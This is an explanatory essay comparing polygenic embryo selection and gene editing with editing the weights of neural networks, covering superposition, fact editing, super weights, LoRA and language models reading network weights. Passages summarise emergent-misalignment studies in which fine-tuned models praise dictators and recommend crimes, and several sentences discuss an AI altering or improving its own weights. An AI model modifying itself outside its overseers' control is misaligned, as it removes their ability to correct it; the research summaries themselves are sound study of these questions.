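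Better data would improve embryo selection, but only up to a point. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a critique of the industry, uses a large study of siblings to cap what an ideal GWAS-based score could explain at 14% of the variance in IQ within families. That gives a gain of about 6 points from ten embryos. Producing more embryos is a poor substitute for a better score, since going from ten embryos to a thousand only about doubles the gain. An older analysis, *Embryo selection*, put the upper bound for ten embryos at 9 points. When it modelled real IVF patients with a 2016 score, and included the embryos lost to abnormalities, freezing, failed implantation and miscarriage, the estimated gain was only 0.4 to 0.7 points.

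Companies report higher figures. *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability* (2026) tests a score built by the embryo-selection company Herasight on 4,642 pairs of siblings. The score explained 16.4% of the variance in a short reasoning test, and most of the association persisted within families. In the formula, the within-family result gives about 5.8 points from ten embryos. Herasight then corrects for the unreliability of the test, which has 13 questions and takes two minutes, raising the gain to about 7.4 points. The correction is reasonable if parents care about ability rather than the result of one quick test. It would also raise the critique's ceiling if the 14% rests on similarly noisy tests. But Herasight has withheld the details needed to compute its score, so outsiders can't reproduce the 16.4%.

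Nucleus Genomics, another company, projects a difference of 14.3 IQ points among ten embryos, according to Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ*. Turley and colleagues explain in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that such a number can mislead because the gap between embryos with extreme scores can be large even when the score predicts poorly. Parents need to know the expected gain. If 14.3 points is the gap between the best and worst of ten embryos, the gain over an average embryo is half that, or about 7 points. Even this gain would require a score that explained about 19% of the variance in IQ, all of it through direct genetic effects.

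So the academic and company estimates are closer than the advertising suggests. With ten usable embryos, they range from about 3 points to just over 7, and most couples have fewer than ten. All the estimates assume that a score estimated in today's adults will work equally well for children who grow up decades later. *Gattaca as a lens on contemporary genetics* points out that it may not, because the relationship between a score and a trait can change with the environment.

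### Editing one gene and editing thousands

Selection can only choose among combinations of the parents' DNA. Editing could in principle go further, and for some diseases a single edit is enough.

Sickle-cell disease is the standard example. *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do* (Porneso, 2026) describes how a specific mutation in the *HBB* gene leads to infections and to attacks of severe pain that last for days or weeks. People who inherit the mutation from both parents develop the disease. In late 2023, British and American regulators approved a treatment that uses CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen sequence. Doctors remove blood-forming stem cells from the patient, edit them and put them back. The edit disables a switch in another gene, *BCL11A*, so that the cells go back to making the form of haemoglobin that babies have before birth. The *HBB* mutation remains. A single edit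 works because the disease has one genetic cause and biologists understood the mechanism well enough to find a way round it.

Polygenicity limits enhancement most clearly by reducing how much each edit can add. If ten variants instead of a thousand produced the same spread of heights in the invented example, each tall copy would have to add 2 centimetres rather than 0.2. Replacing ten short copies with tall ones would then add 20 centimetres to a person's height, compared with 2 centimetres when there are a thousand variants.

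Editing real variants would achieve less, because nobody can be sure which ones to edit. Suppose someone made a hundred edits at sites with the median effect on schooling. The raw estimates add up to 140 extra weeks. If the association at each site shrinks within families as much as the whole polygenic score's does, the total falls to 78 weeks. If also only one site in five is causal, and the others are just nearby variants inherited with it, the total falls to about 16 weeks. Each edit also risks damaging the embryo. If each had a 99% chance of succeeding, the chance of making all hundred without a mistake would be only 37%.

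Most of the causal sites are still unknown, despite a huge increase in data. In Scientific American's *Can CRISPR–Cas9 Boost Intelligence?*, the geneticist James Lee said that CRISPR could "in principle" raise an embryo's expected intelligence considerably, but that researchers had no reliable way of finding the causal sites. The schooling study under discussion at the time had found 74 variants, and the count is now in the thousands.

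Heritable polygenic editing means changing many such sites in an embryo, or in the cells that produce eggs and sperm, so that descendants inherit the changes. It looks more promising for disease than for intelligence, partly for arithmetic reasons. Geneticists often model a disease as the result of a continuous liability that makes people ill when it exceeds a threshold. If 5% of people fall ill, the threshold is 1.64 standard deviations above the average. Edits that lowered an average embryo's liability by one standard deviation would cut its risk to 0.4%. Some diseases also have common variants with fairly large effects, so a handful of edits could produce much of that change. The variants with the largest effects on schooling in Okbay and colleagues' data each explain about 0.04% of the variance. For a common variant, that is about 0.03 standard deviations per copy, so ten of the best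 edits would add at most 0.3 standard deviations.

The disease figures can also overstate the benefit of embryo selection. *Science fictions* uses the example of obesity, defined as a body mass index above 40. Choosing among ten embryos lowers the index by only about one point on average, but it lowers the risk of obesity by nearly 45%, because most obese people in the model are just above the threshold. A person with an index of 40 instead of 41 has nearly all the same health problems. For cancer, where cells either turn malignant or don't, crossing a threshold may make a real difference.

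The boldest proposals would edit the brains of living adults. One plan would inject trillions of editing proteins, packed in fat particles or viruses, to make hundreds of changes in each brain cell. Its proponent estimates that if the average cell received half of the desired edits, IQ might rise by 20 to 100 points. An experiment in mice has made a single edit in about 60% of targeted neurons, but making hundreds at once is much harder. The edits might also have little effect in an adult, because GWAS estimates come from people who have carried their variants since conception, and many of the relevant genes may act mainly while the brain is developing.

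Another objection is that GWAS effects, like gradients in machine learning, are reliable only for small changes, here small differences from the current average. Changing thousands of variants at once is a very large step, so the sum of their estimated effects could be badly wrong. Serious advocates accept this and don't expect editing to produce people with IQs hundreds of points above normal. The two sides disagree about how far from the average additivity stops holding, and human data can't settle this because nobody alive has a genome that far from the average.

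Critics also expect side effects. In the Scientific American article, the psychologist Steven Pinker doubted that parents would ever use CRISPR for intelligence, partly because nobody knows which of the many variants also do harm. Carmi Lab notes that a genetic tendency towards higher IQ is correlated with the risks of anorexia and autism. The Herasight study, however, found that higher scores were associated with fewer symptoms of attention deficit disorder and psychosis in American children, and found no significant link with more autistic symptoms. But a score averages over thousands of variants, some of which could be harmful even if the average is not, so someone choosing a hundred sites to edit would need to know the effects of those particular variants.

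Some people argue that evolution has already used up the easy improvements, leaving mostly slightly harmful mutations or trade-offs in circulation. Editing looks fairly promising if these variants are mostly harmful mutations, since removing them should help, but unpromising if they are mostly trade-offs, since each gain would bring a loss elsewhere. The argument also assumes that human intelligence had stopped evolving, which is doubtful given how recently human brains grew large.

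A GWAS can measure only the variants that people already carry, so even if a trait depends on thousands of variants, a single engineered change could still have a large effect on it. In 1999, the neuroscientist Joe Tsien and colleagues gave mice extra copies of one gene, *NR2B*, which helps build a receptor involved in memory, and the mice remembered better. Whether a similar change would work in people, and with what side effects, is unknown. Finding such a change requires knowledge of the mechanism, which a GWAS's list of associations doesn't provide.

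### What breeders achieved without knowing the genes

Farmers and plant breeders have changed polygenic traits enormously, mostly without knowing any of the genes involved. This is the strongest evidence that polygenicity does not by itself make improvement slow.

Breeders predict the response to selection with the equation *R* = *h*²*S*. *S* is how far the chosen parents exceed the population average, *h*² is the heritability that comes from additive effects, and *R* (unrelated to *R*²) is how far the offspring exceed the old average. In the invented population, height has a total standard deviation of 5 centimetres and a heritability of 80%. If only the tallest tenth became parents, they would be 8.8 centimetres above average, and their children would be 7 centimetres above it. Later generations would gain somewhat less, because the selected parents resemble one another, but ten generations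 could still add about half a metre. Polygenicity lets the response continue for so long because, with a thousand variants, selection changes the frequency of each one only slightly and leaves plenty of variation to select.

Broiler chickens, the kind raised for meat, show how large the changes can be. Researchers at the University of Alberta kept flocks descended from commercial birds of 1957 and 1978 without selecting them further, and raised them beside a commercial strain from 2005. At eight weeks, the 1957 birds weighed about 0.9 kilograms, the 1978 birds 1.8 and the 2005 birds 4.2. All the birds ate the same feed, so the difference was genetic. Breeding for fast growth has also made broilers prone to lameness and heart failure, and farmers have to restrict the feed of the parent flocks, which otherwise become too fat to breed well.

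The Illinois maize experiment ran for much longer. In 1896, researchers at the University of Illinois took 163 ears of an ordinary variety whose kernels were a little under 5% oil. Each generation, they planted seed from the ears with the most oil in one line and the least oil in another. After a hundred generations, the high line had reached about 20% oil, far beyond anything in the original ears, and the low line had almost none. After 48 generations, the researchers had also begun selecting part of each line in the opposite direction. Oil content then fell in the high line and rose in the low line, which showed that plenty of genetic variation remained. Later crosses traced the difference between the lines to around fifty regions of the genome, most with small effects. The high-oil plants yield poorly, so they were never much use to farmers as they stood.

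Dairy cattle are the closest parallel to embryo selection, because breeders now select them with polygenic scores. Milk production per cow in the United States has more than quadrupled since 1950, and breeding accounts for roughly half of the increase. For most of that time, breeders judged a bull by how much milk his daughters gave, so they had to wait years for the daughters to grow up. Genomic selection removes the wait by computing a score at birth from tens of thousands of sites in the bull's DNA. After American breeders adopted it for Holstein cows in 2009, the yearly genetic gain in milk yield rose by half or more, mainly because generations became shorter. Decades of selection for milk had also made cows less fertile. Fertility began to recover after breeders gave it more weight in their selection index, but inbreeding has been increasing faster than before.

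Breeders, unlike gene editors, don't need to know the causal sites. Selection passes on whole stretches of DNA, so a causal variant is usually inherited along with whichever neighbouring variant raises the score.

Some advocates of human enhancement argue by analogy with deep learning. Engineers have improved networks for a decade without understanding how they work, so these advocates think genetic engineers need a large dataset and a way to make changes, but no theory of how genes build a brain. The record of animal breeding supports them, except that breeders succeeded through repeated selection and measurement, and human enhancement has very little of either. Breeders measured every generation of animals, re-estimated their scores and dropped lines that did badly. They could also try things that failed and harmed the animals.

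### Which limits come from polygenicity

The embryo formula gives a rough idea of how much polygenicity limits the gain from embryo selection. If geneticists knew the exact effect of every variant, the *R*² of a score for IQ would rise to the trait's heritability. With a heritability of 60%, the lower of the values that Karavani and colleagues consider, choosing among ten embryos would gain about 12.6 points instead of the 5 points available at an *R*² of 10%. Ignorance of small effects therefore reduces the gain by a factor of about 2.5 in this example. That is a substantial reduction, but even without it parents would get only one modest gain per generation.

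The other limits would remain even if intelligence depended on a single gene. A couple has five or ten embryos to choose from, while a bull can father tens of thousands of calves by artificial insemination. Cattle can have offspring at about two years old, while people take decades. Breeders pair animals as they like and cull the failures, which no decent society would do to people. It would also take just as long to learn whether a child with a single-gene enhancement was healthy and clever.

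The law also limits enhancement, to a degree that varies by country. Munday and Savulescu (2021), in *Three models for the regulation of polygenic scores in reproduction*, list Australia, Britain, Italy, Switzerland and France among the countries that allow embryo selection only to avoid disease. Selecting for other traits is legal in the United States, where Nucleus offers predictions of height, eye colour and intelligence, according to CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing* (December 2026). Live Science (2026) reports that there is no agreed standard for how accurate a score must be before a clinic uses it, and that companies face few requirements to disclose which studies their products are based on. Professional bodies have called the practice premature, according to Porneso. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening*, an academic study of breast-cancer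 scores, found mostly modest differences between sibling embryos and advised against using such scores alone in routine care.

Some of these objections do depend on polygenicity. Showing that a hundred edits are safe is harder than showing that one is, and a regulator can weigh a single known mechanism more easily than thousands of statistical associations. Pleiotropy adds to the difficulty, although editing a single gene can have side effects too.

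Advocates identify a similar bottleneck. An *FAQ* on "reprogenetics", its author's term for engineering the human germline, argues that existing genetic data are probably already good enough to make a future child likely to have a world-class intellect. It says the remaining obstacles are stem-cell biotechnology and then a delay of 15 to 20 years while the children grow up. The claim about the data is optimistic given the gains from choosing among a few embryos, but the *FAQ* considers stronger methods, such as selecting chromosomes or repeating selection over several rounds in the laboratory.

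Repeated selection would turn cells from a chosen embryo into eggs or sperm, use them to create new embryos, and choose again. Nobody can yet do this safely in humans. If it worked, selection would no longer have to wait for each generation to grow up, and five rounds might gain several times as much as one, even though intelligence would be as polygenic as before. The genetic scores used to choose embryos would become less reliable with each round, because recombination separates the variants in the score from the nearby variants that affect intelligence. Cattle breeders correct for this by measuring new animals and updating their estimates, but here there would be no one to measure until the first children had grown up.

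## How widely a network's abilities are spread over its weights

Polygenicity limits genetic editing mainly by keeping the effect of each edit small. Networks might face the same limit if their abilities are spread over billions of weights the way height is spread over thousands of variants. Three claims about this are easily confused: that an ability is spread over many weights, that changing a few weights can alter it, and that changing a few weights can create it in a network that lacks it.

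Thousands of variants contribute to height, but a single-letter change in one gene, *FGFR3*, causes the most common form of dwarfism and makes an adult about 40 centimetres shorter. Nobody knows of a single change that safely adds as much height.

### Three features in two dimensions

Superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons, is the main theoretical reason to expect that abilities will be hard to separate. Suppose a layer with two neurons has to represent three features of a text: being in French, mentioning a dog and containing computer code. The features can have directions 120 degrees apart, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The layer's activity is the sum of the directions of the features present. To read a feature, a later neuron multiplies each of the two neurons' activities by the matching number in that feature's direction, adds the products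 and replaces a negative total with zero.

If the text is in French and has neither of the other features, the activity is (1, 0). The reading for French is 1, and the readings for the dog and the code are both −0.5, which are set to zero. All three results are correct. If the text is in French and mentions a dog, the activity is (0.5, 0.87), and the readings for French and the dog are each 0.5, half the correct value. If all three features are present, their directions cancel, so the activity is (0, 0) and all three readings are zero.

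Researchers call this distortion "interference". It does little harm if the features rarely occur together. If each of three features is present in 1% of texts, independently of the others, two or more occur together in only about three texts in 10,000, so the network can represent the third feature with little interference.

Small trained networks make this trade. Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, found that when features were common, a two-neuron layer represented the two most important ones and ignored the rest. When features were rare, it represented five, arranged as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature that is present gives each of its neighbours a false reading of 0.31. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) identifies such positive overlap as the harmful kind, because setting negative totals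 to zero doesn't remove it. The network can subtract 0.31 from every reading, but a feature at full strength then reads only 0.69.

Because of superposition, an edit aimed at one feature can also change others. In the three-feature example, silencing the first neuron removes French but also lowers the readings for the dog and the code from 1 to 0.75. This resembles pleiotropy, although it arises from geometry and not from any connection between dogs and French.

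A neuron can respond to several features without superposition, however. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that rotating the feature directions has the same effect. For example, two features along (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6) each involve both neurons, but they don't interfere because their directions are at right angles. Editing either neuron would disturb both features, while editing along one direction would leave the other feature unchanged. An ability can therefore look spread out in one set of units and compact in another. This doesn't happen in genetics as long as editors work on DNA sites.

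Single weights in ordinary networks look rather like polygenic variants. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) set weights to zero one at a time and recorded where in a body of text the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule for when each weight mattered, such as after verbs of speech, and the researchers tested the rule on fresh text. Only 0.4% of the sampled weights in Pythia-70m, a small ordinary language model, had a rule that held up reliably. The effects of single weights ranged over four orders of magnitude, but the ordinary models had hardly any weights at the high end. These results are evidence that abilities are spread over many weights, but not proof, because a weight without a simple rule might still have a complicated function of its own.

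### Rewriting one fact

The best-known targeted edits to language models change a single fact, such as which city the Space Needle is in. They grew out of attempts to find where a model stores its facts. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual method, Causal Tracing. Given the words "The Space Needle is in the city of", a model assigned Seattle a probability of 92%. When researchers added random noise to the numbers representing "Space Needle", the probability fell to 0.1%. They then repeated the noisy run, replacing the activity of a few layers with their activity from the run without noise. If Seattle's probability rises again, the copied activity presumably carries the fact.

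On average, the tracing pointed to blocks of neurons in the early and middle layers. Kevin Meng and colleagues built two editing methods on that result: ROME, which changes one weight matrix in one layer, and MEMIT, which works on several layers. ROME treats the matrix as a memory that returns a stored output for each input. Suppose *k* is the activity that enters the matrix *W* when the model reads "Space Needle", and *d* is the desired change in the output. The simplest edit of this type is

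*W*′ = *W* + *d* *k*ᵀ / (*k*ᵀ*k*).

The new matrix returns the old output plus *d* when given *k*, and exactly the old output when given an input at right angles to *k*. GPT-J, the model Hase and colleagues studied, has 6 billion weights, about 67 million of them in the matrix that ROME edits. Rewriting one fact this way changes nearly all 67 million, but two lists containing about 20,000 numbers in total determine every change.

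Hase and colleagues tested whether edits work best in the layers where tracing locates a fact, as they should if an edit replaces the fact where it is stored. They used 652 facts that GPT-J knew. At the layer ROME normally edits, the correlation between tracing results and edit success was slightly negative, at −0.13, and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing result raised this to only 94.8%. Edits averaged 99% at the usual layer and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last, on a scale where 100% means the model is certain of the new answer. The researchers also tried four other versions of the task, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. Tracing helped somewhat in the one designed to resemble tracing as closely as possible, but even there, always editing an early or middle layer worked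 better than using tracing to choose the layer.

The sickle-cell treatment, which edits a different gene from the faulty one, works in a similar way. Each layer of a language model adds to what earlier layers have passed on, so an edit in one place can override a fact stored elsewhere. An AI might therefore be able to alter its own abilities without knowing where they are stored, provided it could test the results. But the scores measure only whether the model gives the new answer to the edited prompt, not whether the old fact is gone or the model reasons consistently with the new one.

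Side effects accumulate with each edit. If an input has an overlap of 0.3 with *k*, the edit shifts its output by 0.3*d*, even if the input has nothing to do with the Space Needle. Two random directions among the 16,384 inputs to GPT-J's matrix overlap by only about 0.8%, so one edit does negligible harm to unrelated facts. But the disturbances add up like the steps of a random walk, in proportion to the square root of the number of edits. After 10,000 edits of this simple kind, a typical unrelated output would have shifted by 78% as much as a deliberately edited one. Real inputs overlap more than random ones, so the shift would be larger in practice. ROME limits the disturbance by using statistics on how other inputs vary.

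Long runs of successive edits do damage models. Earlier edits fade, and eventually general abilities suffer. Newer editing methods reduce the damage by confining each edit to directions that the model barely uses on a sample of other inputs. This allows many more edits, but the supply of unused directions is limited. Genome editors face a similar problem with less control, because every cut carries some risk of damage and they cannot calculate which sites are unused.

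### Narrow training with broad effects

Changing a model's character has proved harder to contain than changing a fact. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on 6,000 examples of insecure computer code, and it began praising dictators and recommending crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, gives their rates of misaligned answers as 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. When Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared.

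The closest thing in networks to pleiotropy is a change made for one purpose that has effects everywhere. These wider effects seem hard to avoid by training more carefully. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on risky financial advice, using several schedules for varying the size of the training steps. No schedule taught the model the advice equally well while leaving its wider behaviour clearly better.

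Nadaf argues that fine-tuning exploits something already in the model. Nadaf had a model with 14 billion weights, not yet fine-tuned on bad data, process the same responses twice, once under instructions describing a reckless speaker and once under instructions describing a cautious one. For each of four subjects (medicine, finance, sport and code), the differences in activity gave four main directions in a space of 5,120 dimensions. The four sets of directions overlapped 657 times as much as random ones would.

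Nadaf then removed these directions from the model's activity throughout fine-tuning on bad advice. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions left them at 27.5%. Adding the directions to the original model, without fine-tuning, produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers. But with these directions removed during fine-tuning, the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour it was being trained on.

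Weight edits did much worse. Nadaf tried three on models that were already misaligned, and none removed the problem. One subtracted the part of the weight change that lay along the persona directions, but that part was only 0.3% of the total, and the edit accomplished nothing. Another cleared the directions from the matrices that write to the model's internal activity. Afterwards, the same small push as before brought the bad behaviour back, and about 97% of the direction had re-formed. A better edit may exist, because all three relied on the same way of translating directions into weights, and Nadaf didn't edit the weight directions in which the fine-tuning changes were most concentrated. In this one model, at least, the disposition was compact in the activity but not in any set of weight changes that Nadaf tried.

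In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) doubt that a single bad persona explains the effect. They measured how close each test question was to the training data in the original model's activity. Closer questions tended to get worse answers after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and badness over 12 combinations of model and dataset. They also compared the directions that separate good from bad answers in differently trained models. The directions from training on bad medical advice and bad financial advice had an overlap of 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code had an overlap of about zero. Removing the medical model's own direction cut its misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code model's direction from it instead raised them to 15.3%.

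These results are hard to reconcile with Nadaf's finding that code shares the common directions. The two studies used different models, and Nadaf measured the directions before fine-tuning, while Li and colleagues measured them afterwards. The findings can both be right if a model has a shared representation of a reckless speaker but each dataset also changes the model in its own way.

The parallel with pleiotropy is only partial, because pleiotropy is a property of a single variant, whereas fine-tuning changes millions of weights at once, and nobody has shown that any one of them affects both code and politics. Selective breeding is a closer comparison. Breeding for one trait changes how common thousands of variants are, and this alters other traits too. For example, chickens bred for fast growth became lame.

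The meaning of the training data also seems to matter. A DNA edit has the same effect whatever the editor's reason for making it, but Betley and colleagues got different results from training on nearly the same code when they changed its stated purpose. This contrast may not hold for every model. In Nadaf's runs, the model trained on code labelled as educational gave at least as many bad answers as the one trained on unlabelled code, though the first training step differed in the expected direction.

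Emergent misalignment is also easy to reverse. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, built training sets from three subjects and four tasks, such as giving advice on medicine or summarising texts on finance. Misalignment spread more readily to other subjects than to other tasks. Training on good examples from almost any single combination of subject and task then brought misalignment close to zero, whichever task had caused it. Geneticists have no equivalent of retraining on a few thousand good examples to undo a harmful side effect. Broad side effects are therefore a smaller obstacle to AI self-improvement than pleiotropy is to gene editing, as long as somebody notices them.

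### Single weights and single directions

A few weights affect a network far more than any common genetic variant affects height. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) set one of the nearly 7 billion weights in Llama-7B, an openly available model, to zero. The model's average accuracy on a set of standard tests fell from 70.1% to 35.1%, and it wrote gibberish. Setting the 7,000 largest other weights to zero lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. The models they examined had at most six of these "super weights" each.

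A super weight produces one enormous number in an early layer, which then passes through the rest of the network almost unchanged. Among other things, this number holds down the probability of very common words. After "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81%. Without the super weight, the most likely next word was "the", at 9%. Restoring the enormous number without the weight recovered only about 42% of the lost accuracy, so the weight must do something else as well.

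Super weights show that a tiny change can destroy an ability that depends on the whole network, much as one mutation can kill an organism. They don't show that language ability is stored in six places. Yu and colleagues also tried making super weights larger, but this improved accuracy only very slightly.

Super weights haven't been found in every model either. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, confirmed that five models with known super weights collapse without them, but removing the largest weights from five other models had no measurable effect. That may partly reflect the search method, since a super weight need not be the largest weight in its model. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which send each piece of text through only a few of many subnetworks. Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Super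 Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, found that removing three of the 6,144 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B made its output repetitive and useless. Wesel (2025), in *Language models are getting harder to kill*, tested single weights in several such models, and only the Qwen3 model lost the ability to write coherently. Wesel suggests that most of these models are designed to spread the work among experts, so that no single weight becomes indispensable.

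Single directions in the activity give much finer control. A persona vector is a direction that corresponds to a character trait, such as flattery or honesty. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, researchers can compute one from just a description of the trait. They collect responses that show the trait and responses that don't, then subtract the model's average activity for the second group from its average for the first. Adding a multiple of this vector to the model's activity strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens it.

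*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%. Steering the model with an honesty vector, taken from the model before fine-tuning, lowered the rate to 24.2% with one method and 20.8% with another. So steering along one direction reversed up to about half of the increase in a model with 70 billion weights.

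Adding a fixed vector to a layer has the same effect as changing the constants that many networks add to a layer's output. In Nadaf's model, that would mean changing 5,120 numbers, or less than one for every two million weights. Changing so few numbers can clearly alter a trait, but the network already had the thousands of connections that turn a push towards honesty into honest answers on tax, medicine or history.

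### Training a few numbers

Fine-tuning tests more directly how much a few numbers can do. The most common method that trains few numbers, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves the original matrix unchanged and learns a correction that is the product of two thin matrices. A rank-8 correction to a matrix with 2,048 rows and columns needs only 32,768 numbers but changes all 4.2 million entries. Subramanian and colleagues used LoRA to train 2.1 million numbers, or 0.16% of the total, in a model called OLMo-1B. The model's accuracy on multiple-choice science questions rose from 61% to 67%.

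They also trained only the largest weights, and accuracy fell to about 25%, which is what guessing would give. They chose these weights because they expected the most important ones to be the best to change. The result was the same whether they trained 100 weights or 8,192, and whether or not they included each weight's neighbours in the matrix. Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights from the same layers raised accuracy to 64%. Evidently, a weight can be a poor choice to train even if removing it does great harm. An AI that tried to improve itself by editing its most influential weights would therefore be using a poor strategy.

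Fine-tuning can work with even fewer numbers. Subramanian and colleagues cite an experiment in which Armen Aghajanyan and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, an older language model, to decide whether two sentences meant the same thing. Aghajanyan's team trained just 200 numbers, each of which moved the model's weights along a random pattern, and got 90% of the performance of full fine-tuning.

At 16 bits each, 200 numbers amount to 400 bytes, less than the text of this paragraph and too little to hold a knowledge of English. RoBERTa had already learned English from a huge amount of text, and the 200 numbers only adapted that knowledge to a new question, so results like these don't show that a few numbers can create an ability. The 2.1 million numbers in the LoRA experiment amount to about 4 megabytes, enough to hold a good deal of new information, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the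 gain came from new knowledge and how much from better use of old knowledge.

This sets a limit on what small edits can achieve. An edit of a few numbers can create an ability if the network already has nearly all the parts, or if the ability is simple. If the ability requires a lot of information that the network lacks, as a new language does, the edit has to supply that information, whoever or whatever chooses the edit. The limit concerns the size of the edit, not the opacity of the weights. It is looser than the genetic limit because a single LoRA file can adjust millions of weights in a coordinated way, while making a hundred edits to a genome safely is difficult.

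### Networks trained to be sparse

How widely a network's abilities are spread over its weights depends partly on its training. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. For each of 20 simple tasks, they removed as much of the network as they could without spoiling its performance. The remaining parts, called circuits, were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

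One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this had nine connections, so a few weights held the whole ability. One neuron detected quotation marks, another told single marks from double ones, and a later component copied the answer to the end of the text. Another circuit averaged a signal over all the preceding text to judge how deeply lists were nested. The researchers predicted from this that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close the brackets wrongly. The model did make this error, as did ordinary models of similar ability.

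Sparse training also makes single weights much easier to interpret. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found that 15% of the nonzero weights in Gao and colleagues' sparse model had a rule that held up on fresh text. When they compared a sparse and an ordinary model with the same architecture, the share was 9.6% in the sparse model and 1.5% in the ordinary one. Most of the nonzero weights in a sparse model are still unexplained.

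Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of equal ability. They did not manage to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they don't expect the method to produce readable frontier models. For now, a successor that an AI could edit by hand would have to be much weaker than an ordinary model.

Rewriting the weights of an ordinary model after training may take fewer resources. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that replaces a weight matrix with the product of two matrices that are mostly zeros. Each column of the first matrix and the matching row of the second form a path from a few inputs to a few outputs, and researchers can switch off each path separately. For the same loss of accuracy, the method used less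 than 1% of the data that rival methods need, and its circuits generally had fewer connections. It worked on single matrices in models as large as Qwen3.5-27B. Yan and colleagues have replaced all the main matrices at once only in GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with about 124 million weights, and there they had to retrain the nonzero entries to stop errors from building up.

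## What language models can read and repair in trained networks

In November 2026, researchers at MIT tested whether a language model could work out what a network's weights do and then change them, which the opacity argument treats as impractical. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) gave the weights of other networks to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released that September. Astra named the games that small networks had learned to play, and it wrote working networks from scratch. It also repaired a small language model, Qwen3.5-0.8B. By changing 0.016% of the model's weights, it raised the score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, from 7.9% to 48.1%. Astra was not allowed to train anything. Takehi and colleagues coined the term weight-space programming for this kind of work and predicted that language models would soon optimise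 weights directly.

Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, points out that Astra read the small networks as plain text, without tools, but wrote and ran Python programs to study the language models. Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, considers the repairs and the written networks well measured, because Takehi and colleagues scored them over hundreds or thousands of trials. The readings are weaker evidence, because they consist of three or four correct answers about toy networks.

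### Naming what a network does

In the first experiment, Astra received a network's 17,253 weights as text. The network had learned by trial and error to play one of four simple video games on a small grid, and Astra named the right game every time. It reported 99% confidence in its answer for Breakout, in which the player uses a paddle to bounce a ball at a wall of bricks.

Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) at the Alan Turing Institute in London repeated the test in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*. Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 each named the game in all 12 attempts. When the researchers shuffled the numbers within each weight matrix, both did no better than chance, so the models had been using the weights.

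The task is easier than it sounds, though. The prompt specified which inputs stood for the player, moving objects, obstacles and rewards, and each weight in the first layer belongs to one square of the board. Goedecke (2026) plotted these weights as a heat map with a few lines of code and argues, in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, that a person could recognise most of the games from it. In Breakout, for example, the weights for the player form a line along the bottom. Goworek and colleagues also trained networks on three games they had invented. On these, Astra worked out where things were on the board but mostly missed how the games worked, such as which action did what, and often named a familiar game instead.

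A language model can also seem to read a network's weights when it is actually relying on its memory of well-known datasets. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of image classifiers with about 125,000 weights each, without naming the images or classes. Claude correctly identified networks trained on CIFAR-10, a well-known collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. But it also named CIFAR-10 for three networks trained on pictures of fast food, and it mistook a network that classified satellite images with 99.57% accuracy for one that recognised animals.

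Ahmed then reordered the outputs of a CIFAR-10 network, which left its accuracy unchanged. Opus 5.5 still grouped the four vehicle outputs together, but it labelled them as the animals that normally occupy those positions. Its arithmetic was correct, but it had taken the labels from memory. Ahmed tested only one model, mostly once per condition, but the reordering is a good control because it shows whether a correct answer came from calculation or memory.

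Reading without tools also gets harder as networks grow. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (Oksanen, 2026) cites an experiment by Liu and Yang in which Astra read networks of 353 weights reliably but did worse at 3,457. The labelled inputs probably helped Astra succeed on the game networks, which had 17,253 weights.

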